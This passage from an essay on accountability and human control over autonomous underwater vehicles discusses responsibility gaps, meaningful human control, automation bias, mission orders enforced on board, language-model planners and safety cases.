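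Tibebu and Shemtaga's own axioms make that doubtful, because the foreseeability rule limits each party's share of responsibility to the probability of the accident that the party foresaw. The chance of cutting a cable on this mission was about 5 per cent. If all five parties knew only that figure, none of them may carry a share above 0.05, and together they can carry at most 0.25. The model also lets the vehicle take a share, which Matthias and Sparrow would reject, but the total is still far below 1. Completeness therefore fails even without a loop, whatever the level of autonomy, and it would fail in the same way for a crew that dropped an anchor on the cable. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the probabilities foreseen by everyone involved add up to at least 1, which is untrue of most accidents.

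Completeness is also questionable. The legal rule cited to support it is that each of several wrongdoers can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, but under that rule the shares add up to more than 1.

The probability of a harm does not limit how much blame someone can deserve for it. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, knowing that the chance of killing them is one in six. If the stranger dies, the shooter deserves all the blame, not one sixth of it. A survey is a far better reason to take a risk, but the same reasoning applies. If a 5 per cent chance per dive of cutting someone else's cable was too great a risk to take, an owner who knew the figure and launched anyway can be fully to blame for the cut.

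## Meaningful human control when the link is broken

An owner who launches a vehicle knowing it might cut a cable can be fully to blame if it does, whether or not anyone was in control of it at the time. Many people who write about autonomous machines think someone should be. They call for *meaningful human control*, which means enough human involvement that the machine's actions respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person. On one reading of the phrase, an AUV beneath an ice shelf is out of control as soon as it loses contact, while another reading allows its operators to establish control before it leaves the quay.

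### A phrase from the debate on armed drones

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. In March 2013 a British minister assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's doctrine held that a drone firing based on its sensors alone could be legal, provided that it assessed the laws of war correctly. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 (2013) replied that the minister's promise was too vague to rely on and proposed a test for each attack. Under this test, the operator and the planners must have enough information about the target, its surroundings, why the system suggested it and the weapon's likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who weighed the information must be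 accountable for the outcome. Article 36 did not accept setting a mission's parameters as sufficient control, because somebody would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon.

People adopted the phrase without the test. It had become a standard term in United Nations talks by May 2014, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, listeners could take the object of control to be the whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. One early proponent, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says the idea concerned the processes and rules by which people manage war and never required physical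 control of the weapon. That is hard to reconcile with Article 36's position, which was that an operator should take positive action in every attack. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still finds no universally accepted definition.

Whether a human controls an AUV depends on what is being controlled. The owner controls the system as a whole, because the owner can choose not to deploy it, but nobody controls the individual landing on the seventh day.

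### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from an account of ordinary human responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help recognises the reason to go out but cannot act on it, so the first part fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the way its users decide, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

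- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on them.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates tracking. It did well on new pictures, but it relied on snow, which happened to be in most of the wolf pictures. To find out whether a program tracks wolves, a tester has to ask what it would do if the wolf stood on grass or the husky stood in snow.

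A seabed classifier can fail in the same way. If most of the cables in its training images lay on top of the sand and cast a sharp sonar shadow, it may have learned to detect the shadow. It would then pass any test that used similar images, but still land the vehicle on a half-buried cable. The vehicle would be avoiding shadows when its owner wants it to avoid cables. People have to decide, for each purpose, how often the classifier may be wrong before tracking fails, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set a threshold.

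This condition does not require a communications link. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a person can be in control without being close to the effects in space or time. But a long silence is a problem because tracking also requires that the machine would behave differently if the relevant human reasons changed. Suppose that on the third day of a ten-day survey, a ship begins laying a new cable across the area. The owner now has a strong reason to keep the vehicle off that strip but cannot communicate with it, so the vehicle keeps acting on the reasons its owner had at launch. Those reasons are more likely to be out of date the longer the mission lasts and the more other activity there is in the area.

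Tracing works as it does for a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the time of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. The condition is demanding because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know exactly how limited it is but assume that its commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Because no one has both kinds of understanding, the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

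The survey company is in the same position if the trainer knows that the classifier is poor at detecting half-buried cables but considers the landings the owner's responsibility, while the owner accepts that responsibility but believes the classifier detects everything. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots have a duty to check, before they enter a cockpit, whether its systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. An AUV's owner has to rely on the check alone, because they can't override the system once the link is broken, as a pilot sometimes can in flight.

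A use can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon on an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

### The argument that underwater control fails

Albrecht and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, apply the idea to ships and underwater vehicles and understand it more strictly. For them, what separates control from mere oversight is how directly a person takes part in the machine's individual decisions. Someone who reads the logs after every dive and withdraws a vehicle model that misbehaves is overseeing the fleet, perhaps very well, without controlling any single act. Their argument has five steps:

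1. Meaningful human control closes responsibility gaps by keeping a person close enough to the machine's decisions to be responsible for them, so it has to reach every ethically weighty decision.
2. This takes a link good enough for the person to intervene, and enough expertise to judge what the machine proposes.
3. An AUV under water usually has no such link.
4. Meaningful human control is therefore unavailable for much of what AUVs do.
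5. Where a responsibility gap would be intolerable, as it may be with weapons, full autonomy is unjustified.

In their conclusion, Albrecht and colleagues do not object to an autonomous vehicle if its work raises no special ethical concern and its risk is demonstrably low. In such cases they would rely on other safeguards, and they quote the EU expert group's principle that less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance.

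They accept a person on the loop for less sensitive work but reject human in command as a form of meaningful control. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, takes a similar position on weapons, arguing for a ban on those with a human out of the loop while accepting some with a human on the loop.

Albrecht and colleagues also argue that a perfect link would not solve the problem. People build highly autonomous machines to gain speed or accuracy, or to take humans out of the work, and a person who has to approve every decision either slows the machine down or approves without thinking. This argument is convincing for a missile defence system but less so for a survey AUV, which in most cases works alone because it has no link, and could usually wait half an hour for an answer if it had a link.

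The alternatives they recommend are a weaker part of the argument. Where full autonomy is unjustifiable, they would use AI for decision support or give it only the ethically uncritical parts of a job. Decision support needs the link just as much as a veto does. Liu and Xu's scheme has the same problem. It lets AI act alone on low-risk tasks, requires human supervision for moderate risks and leaves high-risk decisions to people. Nobody can supervise a vehicle that is out of contact, so moderate-risk tasks would have to be reclassified as low or high risk. Dividing the job is more promising. A vehicle can photograph the seabed on one dive, people on deck can choose the landing sites, and the vehicle can take its samples on a second dive. This takes extra days at sea, and the seabed may change between dives.

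### Control through briefing, orders and certification

The most disputed claim is that control must reach every important decision. Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed more than 50 practitioners of military targeting, thinks this misdescribes how armed forces already work. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Ekelhof follows the pilot of a crewed F-16 sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a choice of weapons and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch at about the moment the computer suggests, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound,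 gathers intelligence about it or considers whether the attack is lawful.

If control means an informed decision at the moment of release, this pilot hardly has it, despite being in the cockpit. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across many people and stages, and that the useful question is how the whole organisation controls its critical decisions. Roorda (2015) had argued from similar premises in *NATO's Targeting Process* that armed forces may, in many situations, lawfully use weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input, if people follow steps like NATO's and make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that distance does not rule out control, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know how the weapon behaves in that setting, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether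 anyone could switch it off, and an official duty to know these things does not ensure that the commander knows them.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human *certification*. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) sets out the proposal in two layers. In the first, people certify in advance that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. In the second, the weapon's makers and buyers prove by rigorous testing that it identifies such targets better than humans do in similar circumstances. Cummings supports this with two disasters. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq had direct control of their weapons but mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because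 planners had supplied the wrong coordinates days before the flight, and the line of accountability for that error was clear.

Nothing done in harbour could count as control of the survey AUV's landing on day seven under Article 36's test, which was written for weapons, or under the stricter reading of Albrecht and colleagues. Under Ekelhof's approach, control could lie in the planner's choice of area, the trainer's tests and the owner's mission order. Under Cummings's, it would depend on whether the planner had cleared the area for landings and whether the classifier finds buried cables at least as reliably as an experienced ROV pilot looking at the same images, a comparison that a trainer can run in a week.

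The F-16 example supports advance control only up to a point, because people chose that compound. The AUV is like the bomb if the planner picks its 100 landing sites from a chart, but not if the AUV picks them itself. In a 2019 proposal, Cummings also distinguished between these cases, approving of weapons that strike fixed, well-mapped targets but judging computer vision far too unreliable for moving or unexpected ones. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but the AUV's owner still has to show that a particular classifier works on a particular kind of seabed.

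Albrecht and colleagues therefore seem to ask for too much when the facts that matter are known before launch, or when someone has measured how well the machine judges them. In those cases, a pilot watching live would prevent few additional accidents. Their demand is much harder to dismiss when the right decision depends on something that nobody has charted, specified or tested, because an owner cannot brief a vehicle about a situation that nobody imagined.

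### When the person in the loop controls nothing

Restoring the link would not guarantee control either. Albrecht and colleagues describe *rubber stamping*, in which an operator who lacks the expertise or time to assess the machine's decisions approves them anyway. They compare it to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A second failure, *automation bias*, affects people who could judge the matter themselves but give the machine's output too much weight. They may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because no alarm sounded.

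Overload can lead even a competent operator to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Programming vehicles to postpone decisions until they regain contact keeps a person in the loop but makes this more likely. If ten AUVs surface on the same morning with ten proposed landing sites each, an operator who spends three minutes on each site needs five hours. The vehicles drift while they wait, and the operator will be tempted to approve the last fifty sites together.

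*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes how researchers measure automation bias by counting the cases in which someone gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a version of this method with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

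Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the public had more reason to take advice because they were worse at the task. In the practice round they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The finding about tested advisers is more useful to anyone training AUV operators. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while the public made almost no distinction.

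Making the machine more accurate does not cure the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a classifier get 300 sites right probably won't look hard at the next one. Screen design also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. If an AUV operator can approve a site with one click but has to plot a new one to refuse it, some bad sites will get through simply because refusing takes more work.

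The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Cummings blames it for many targeting errors, but *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the research on time limits ambiguous and suggests that their effect depends on the task. Distrust of an automated system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

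### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For a decision *X* with possible values *x*, the entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

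Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *X* what the operator decides. If the operator has the final word, the human share of the outcome is

$$\text{Share} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose an AUV within acoustic range assesses 100 sites and recommends landing at 80 and not landing at the other 20. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the decisions have an entropy of 0.72 bits, but anyone who has seen the recommendations can predict every decision, so the share is 0 / 0.72 = 0. If the operator refuses 8 of the 80 landings and accepts every other recommendation, the entropy is 0.86 bits, of which 0.38 remain once the recommendations are known, so the share is 0.38 / 0.86, or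 about 44 per cent.

Douer and Meyer used the model to work out what a rational operator would do, assuming that person and machine work from independent evidence toward the same outcome. The result depends mainly on how well each can tell a target from something that resembles one. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, the human share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero. The model does not account for time, so it can give the same score whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. That limits its use underwater, where a veto can arrive after the vehicle has landed.

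Douer and Meyer then tested the predictions in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed them a system's classification of the item. For half of the students, the lengths of defective and intact items were easy to tell apart, and for the other half they overlapped heavily. Every student did 100 trials with a system that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and 100 with one that classified 69 per cent correctly.

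| Student's own evidence | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest discrepancy is in the second row. Students with poor evidence and a good system kept overruling it, and together they performed worse than the system would have alone. An operator on a ship looking at a heavily compressed sonar image is in much the same position, but may not find out for days whether a decision was right, whereas the students found out after every trial.

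A high share therefore doesn't prove good control. The second AUV operator scores 44 per cent whether the eight refusals were well judged or random, and someone who ignored the vehicle and tossed a coin for each site would score 100. A score of zero over a short record is also ambiguous, because the operator may have checked every site carefully and agreed each time. An owner can test whether the operator is checking by slipping a few plainly bad sites into the list and seeing whether the operator refuses them.

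Once an AUV is out of contact, the human share of each decision is zero by definition. In the model, the settings that designers and trainers chose count as part of the machine, so this figure leaves out the control people exercised on land. The model does help decide what to ask the operator when a link is available. The operator will seldom read a poor image better than the classifier does, but may have heard that a cable ship crossed the area yesterday, which the vehicle has no way to detect.

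## Limits set before launch and enforced on board

For most of a long dive, the vehicle is out of contact with its operator. Crewed submarines can be out of contact for weeks, so navies give captains written orders before they leave port, covering which tasks to attempt, in what order, and what to do if one fails. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Robert McGhee and the ethicist George Lucas, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, have adapted this approach to uncrewed vehicles. People write the orders and limits on land, and software on board enforces them.

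### Three layers, modelled on a crew

Their software design, the Rational Behavior Model, dates from 1993. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, compare its three levels to the ranks on a submarine:

- The execution level does the work of the sailors who handle the rudders, diving planes and engine, and reacts in real time.
- The tactical level corresponds to the watch officers. It combines those simple actions into behaviours such as following waypoints or searching an area, and it maintains the vehicle's model of its surroundings.
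- The strategic level corresponds to the captain and chooses the next task. It does no arithmetic and keeps no track of time or position. All it receives from below is a report that the last task succeeded, failed or could not continue without breaking a limit.

The top level has so little information by design. It can be a *finite-state machine*, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next by a fixed rule. Here each state is a phase of the mission. If *Q* is the set of phases, including the possible endings, and *R* the set of reports, the mission orders amount to a function

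$$\delta: Q \times R \to Q$$

Both sets are small, so if the mission contains no loops, a person can follow every path from launch to finish. Nobody could check every arrangement of sand and rock that a sonar classifier might encounter.

### The search and sample mission

*An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) demonstrates the method on a five-phase mission. Before carrying out each phase, the vehicle must establish that it can do so without breaking a constraint.

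| Phase | On success | On failure | If a constraint forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Phase 3 | Phase 5 | Abort |
| 3. Search Area B | Phase 4 | Phase 4 | Abort |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C | Phase 5 | Phase 5 | Abort |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Mission failed | Abort |

If the search of Area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample and moves on to Area B. If the search succeeds but the sampling tube jams, it goes straight back to base. The searches of Area B and the meeting in Area C lead to the same next phase whether they succeed or fail. A constraint might forbid the vehicle to work near fishing boats. If it then detects trawlers in Area A, it gives up both searches and heads for the meeting in Area C. If it first detects them in Area B, it aborts the mission.

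Before launch, a mission specialist rehearses the orders by playing the part of the lower levels. The program prints each command, and the specialist types in whether it succeeded. Without constraints, the mission has six possible sequences of answers. With them, it has eight yes-or-no questions but only 19 possible sequences, because most runs end early. Brutzman and colleagues examined all 19 and agreed that the orders were correct. In their scheme, the senior specialist then approves the orders and can be legally accountable for errors in them. Other named people are responsible for each stage of translating the orders into the vehicle's code. The owner of a survey AUV could divide responsibility in the same way.

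Rehearsal can also show that the orders themselves are unwise. Brutzman and colleagues asked why a vehicle that fails to get a sample in Area A should go home instead of trying Area B. They concluded that only a higher authority could answer.

However, people can check every path and still approve a mistake, even in a mission with five phases and three expert reviewers. Under the written constraint and the printed code, a vehicle that is forbidden to search Area A goes to Phase 4, but in the printed test log it goes to Area B. The number of sequences also fits the log better than the code. There are 3 ways to finish from Phase 5, so there are 4 from Phase 4, 5 from Phase 3 and 9 from Phase 2. If a forbidden search leads to Phase 4, as in the code, the total is 4 + 9 + 5 = 18. If it leads to Phase 3, as in the log, the total is 5 + 9 + 5 = 19. The team therefore seems to have tested and approved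 a version that broke its own rule, though it may have corrected the code before publication.

### Checking the orders by logic

Software can do some of the checking. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* describes a validation step based on description logic, a formal language for stating what kinds of things exist and how they may be related. This lets a reasoning program search a set of orders for contradictions. The rules require a mission to start with exactly one goal and forbid any goal from following itself. A vehicle may take on a mission only if it can perform every goal and recognise when it is about to break any constraint.

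That last requirement matters most when nobody is supervising the vehicle. An order to stay 500 metres from fishing boats has no effect on a vehicle that cannot detect them, and it is better to discover this before launch. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems and Robots* describes the aim as confidence that vehicles will do what people tell them to do and avoid what people forbid. Checking a mission's logic provides only part of this confidence. It would not have caught the wrong turn to Area B, because a mission from Area A to Area B is logically consistent.

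### The usual limits

Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to be a yes-or-no question that a person, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors can answer. One of their examples is whether the vehicle is staying 1,000 metres to the side of a shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep. An order such as "take care near shipping" is too vague to check this way.

Most missions are confined to an area on the chart, with a maximum and sometimes a minimum depth. The survey company could add a no-landing strip around every charted cable. The required width depends on how accurately the vehicle can estimate its position. It cannot receive satellite navigation signals underwater, so its error grows as it travels. If the error is 0.5 per cent of the distance covered, a vehicle that has travelled 20 km without a position fix could be 100 metres off, and a 100-metre strip would no longer protect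 the cable.

Time limits apply to the whole mission or to a single phase. They also make rehearsal possible, because a search that could circle forever would create an endless number of paths to rehearse. With a time limit, the search eventually counts as a failure, which the orders already cover.

A battery reserve should bring the vehicle home. The simplest version is a minimum voltage, like the one that the operators of Morpheus set, but this ignores how far away home is. If the vehicle uses power *P*, travels at speed *v* through the water and has to cover a distance *d* against a current *c*, the return takes an energy of

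$$E = \frac{P\,d}{v - c}$$

A vehicle 17 km under an ice shelf, as far in as Ran went, needs about 3.1 hours to get out at 1.5 metres per second in still water. Against a current of 0.5 metres per second, it needs 4.7 hours and 50% more energy, so a planner who assumes still water could lose the vehicle.

Finally, planners can forbid an action outright or require permission for it. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) requires permission for lethal force. A vehicle that is out of contact cannot get permission, so this rule forbids the action unless the planners let the vehicle surface to request it.

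### A safe fallback depends on the place

A vehicle also needs instructions for what to do after it reaches a limit. In the 2012 mission, "abort" ends the program, and the orders don't specify what the vehicle does next. Brutzman and McGhee's diagrams add some endings. The robot halts in each, then prepares for recovery after a success, deploys a beacon if it can no longer operate, or awaits orders after an unplanned failure. They drew these diagrams mainly for aircraft and surface boats, and halting to await orders is no use to an AUV at depth.

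In open water, the usual response is to surface, where the AUV can fix its position, contact its owner by satellite and wait for a boat. Designers generally make AUVs slightly buoyant so that they rise even without power.

Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that tries to surface will be pinned against the ice, where it cannot call for help or be collected. Going back the way it came is a better fallback, but this requires navigation, propulsion and energy, any of which may have failed. A planner therefore needs a series of fallbacks that each require less of the vehicle than the last: retrace the route, then steer a compass course towards open water, then stop and switch on an acoustic beacon so that a search party can at least find it.

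In a shipping lane, the vehicle can surface, but doing so puts it in the path of ships whose crews may not see it. It should stay deep until it has left the lane, or settle on the bottom if the water is shallow enough and the seabed is clear. A mission that crosses all three kinds of water needs a different fallback for each, and the vehicle has to determine which kind it is in. If its position estimate is off by 200 metres at the edge of the ice, it may try to surface under the shelf.

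### Situations that nobody wrote a rule for

The main objection to setting limits before launch is that people cannot write rules for situations they have not imagined. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the number of rules grows exponentially as faults combine. Ten faults that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations.

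Rules also depend on accurate perception. In the survey case, an order never to land on a cable would not have protected the cable, because the classifier labeled the landing site as sand and the vehicle would have detected no violation. In the 2012 rehearsals, a person typed the answer each time the program displayed a prompt about whether ethical execution was possible. Brutzman and colleagues conceded that a robot's coded judgments could not be expected to match a human's.

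They reply that a machine doesn't need good judgment in doubtful cases if it refrains from acting in them. They give the example of an AUV following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine reserve. The AUV either abandons the mission and returns or refers the decision to its commanders. If it is out of contact, it can only abandon the mission and return.

Designers have to build in this caution deliberately. The 2012 test program counts every reply except "n" or "nil" as a yes, so a tester who typed "unsure" would let the phase go ahead. This shortcut is harmless with an expert at the keyboard, but a vehicle needs to treat anything other than a clear yes as a no.

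When the survey AUV refrains from landing, it loses only a sample. Suppose it lands only when the classifier's confidence is very high, and this reduces the share of cables missed from one in ten to one in fifty. Over 100 landings, with the same number of cables as before, the chance of a strike falls from about 5 per cent to about 1. But the rule doesn't prevent strikes when the classifier misses a cable with high confidence, so a no-landing strip around charted cables is also worth having. The strip won't protect a cable that a trawler has dragged away from its charted position, though Brutzman and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about seabed hazards because charts usually show them. Refraining also works badly under ice, where a vehicle that stops because its confidence is low may never come back.

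### Language models on board

Chen and colleagues try to cover unforeseen faults with a large language model. If the vehicle stays too far off its path or heading for several control cycles, or a sensor keeps reporting a rudder fault, the model proposes a new route, speed and turning radius. A conventional program checks that the route stays within a boundary, that the speed is allowed, and that the damaged vehicle can make the turns. For the turning radius *R*, it requires

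$$R \ge \max\left(\frac{L}{2\sin\delta},\ \frac{u^2}{a}\right)$$

where *L* is the vehicle's length, *δ* the largest rudder angle still effectively available, *u* the speed and *a* the greatest sideways acceleration the rudder can produce. If a plan fails, the model receives the names of the failed checks and tries again. After too many failures, the vehicle holds its last valid heading and slows down.

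In a lake trial with the lower rudder missing, the model widened the turns from 4 metres to 12 and halved the speed to 1 knot, which reduces the sideways acceleration needed to a twelfth. The plan passed its check at the first attempt and the vehicle completed its mission. But the vehicle sent its data to a program on shore over a mobile phone network, so the trial did not test the model out of contact. Chen and colleagues had also measured beforehand how tightly the vehicle could turn without that rudder. The program checking the plan needed a rule for this fault, although the model may not have. Their last resort, holding a heading, suits a lake better than an ice cavity, where it could take the vehicle further in.

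*Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy* (Buchholz, Carlucho and colleagues, 2025) gives language models much more authority. A group of them replaces the main control program, and a filter blocks commands that exceed limits such as a maximum speed or depth. The system succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of simulated obstacle-avoidance trials, and in 40 to 80 per cent of trials where it planned a route from a picture of a map. In a tank experiment, the team gave some orders that did not mention obstacles, to test whether the system would follow them literally, and it planned a collision. A filter that checks only speed and depth would let such a plan through. The system can also write and install new software during a mission, and 7 of its 10 attempts at an emergency navigation program worked. This ability could rescue a vehicle, but it raises the same problem as a classifier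 that keeps learning at sea.

Other engineers leave the model less to decide. *CORAL* (2026) suggests why. It describes models that interpret images and text as slow, lacking information about how a vehicle moves and prone to inventing things, and reports that an earlier system that queried one at every step often collided. In Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026), *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, the language model chooses an action and a learned model of the vehicle's physics sets how long it lasts. In five simulated missions, the AUV reached every goal without a collision.

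Models trained to steer directly are improving too. *NereidVLA* (2026), trained on about two million marine examples, succeeded in 78.75 per cent of trials in a laboratory pool, against 47.5 per cent for another model. Marine data seems to matter, since *AQUAACT* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that large models trained on land data did no better underwater than small ones trained from scratch.

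*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with the kind of formal description that the Naval Postgraduate School uses. Ellis and colleagues asked their models whether a simulated vehicle without an arm could inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. Given a list of what each job requires, the best model correctly answered in all five runs that only the inspection was possible. Without the list, it was right in two of five. A logical validator can check a vehicle against such a list without a language model. The best model also produced workable plans for every simple inspection but for only 40 per cent of the anode tests. An operator could approve or edit each action, which again requires a link. The models ran on a laptop, and a vehicle out of contact is similarly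 restricted to models small enough to run on board.

Celi and colleagues propose that language models assist while the existing software stays in control of the vehicle. Any action that affects the vehicle would still have to pass the usual safety checks and meet the mission's constraints. On board, a model could choose which information is worth sending over a slow link. They present this as a view based on experience at sea, not on experiments, and do not rule out giving models direct control in future. A vehicle under the ice would have to keep to the orders and fallbacks that people tested before launch, because nobody could review a new plan.

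The three-layer design could allow a model somewhat more freedom. A language model could work out how to search Area A while the tested orders still determine what follows a success, a failure or a forbidden action. A time limit would end a search that runs too long, and a boundary check would reject a route that leaves the area. Neither check can establish whether the shape on the sonar is a cable, so the owner still needs to know how often the software gets that wrong.

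## How to show that an unsupervised robot is safe enough

The survey AUV's owner, the cable company, the insurer and perhaps a regulator all need to know how often its classifier mistakes a cable for sand. None of them can watch the vehicle at work, so the owner has to convince the others before launch, usually with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

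### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the chance of cutting a cable on this ten-day survey is below 1 per cent" rather than "the vehicle is safe". The argument then splits that claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. For a survey with 100 landings, the owner could argue that at most one landing site in 200 has a cable beneath it and that the classifier misses at most one cable in 50, which together keep the chance just under 1 per cent. Charts and earlier surveys would support the first claim, and tests on known cables would support the second. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of symbols for goals, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that links them.

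The case holds only within an operating envelope: the places, times, conditions and actions for which people have approved the robot. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) holds that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and should spell out what it does not guarantee. For the survey, the envelope might be sandy seabed between 50 and 300 metres deep. If the vehicle strays over gravel, the case no longer applies, so the case must also include evidence that the vehicle can detect when it has left the envelope.

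### What regulators expect

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024. Six British regulators and assurance bodies, including the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, discussed what they would want in the case that an inspection robot is safe. They asked for a hazard analysis from early in the design, a comparison of alternative designs, and tests in simulation and in the real world. The case should state its assumptions, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and show that the safety system is independent of the AI. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's job.

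One item on their list, a guarantee that human operators can intervene when needed, is difficult to provide for an AUV. The same workshop concluded that cases for autonomous robots must allow for the absence of human oversight. An owner whose vehicle will be out of contact can meet only the second requirement, by showing that the vehicle copes with the events an operator would otherwise handle.

The workshop's underwater example was inspecting the poles that hold up a pier, a job divers now do. Two robots with cameras and grippers swim from pole to pole on up to four hours of battery power. They photograph each pole and pinch it at several heights to test whether it is sound, and they surface if the battery runs low or something breaks. The participants wanted evidence that the robots could interpret unpredictable surroundings, cope with both inshore and offshore conditions, and repeat the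 task many times without getting worse at it. They also wanted the case to say who is accountable if the robots fail.

These are headings for a safety case more than tests that a robot could pass or fail, since nobody set a limit on how often a robot may misjudge a pole. That limit matters because a robot can surface safely after judging a rotten pole sound, which leaves the people on the pier in danger. The safety case therefore has to cover the inspection results as well as the robot's movements. The group discussing nuclear sites also worried about missed inspections. It advised developers to restrict their safety claims to the autonomous parts of a system and to use proven technology for the rest.

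### Methods, and what each requires

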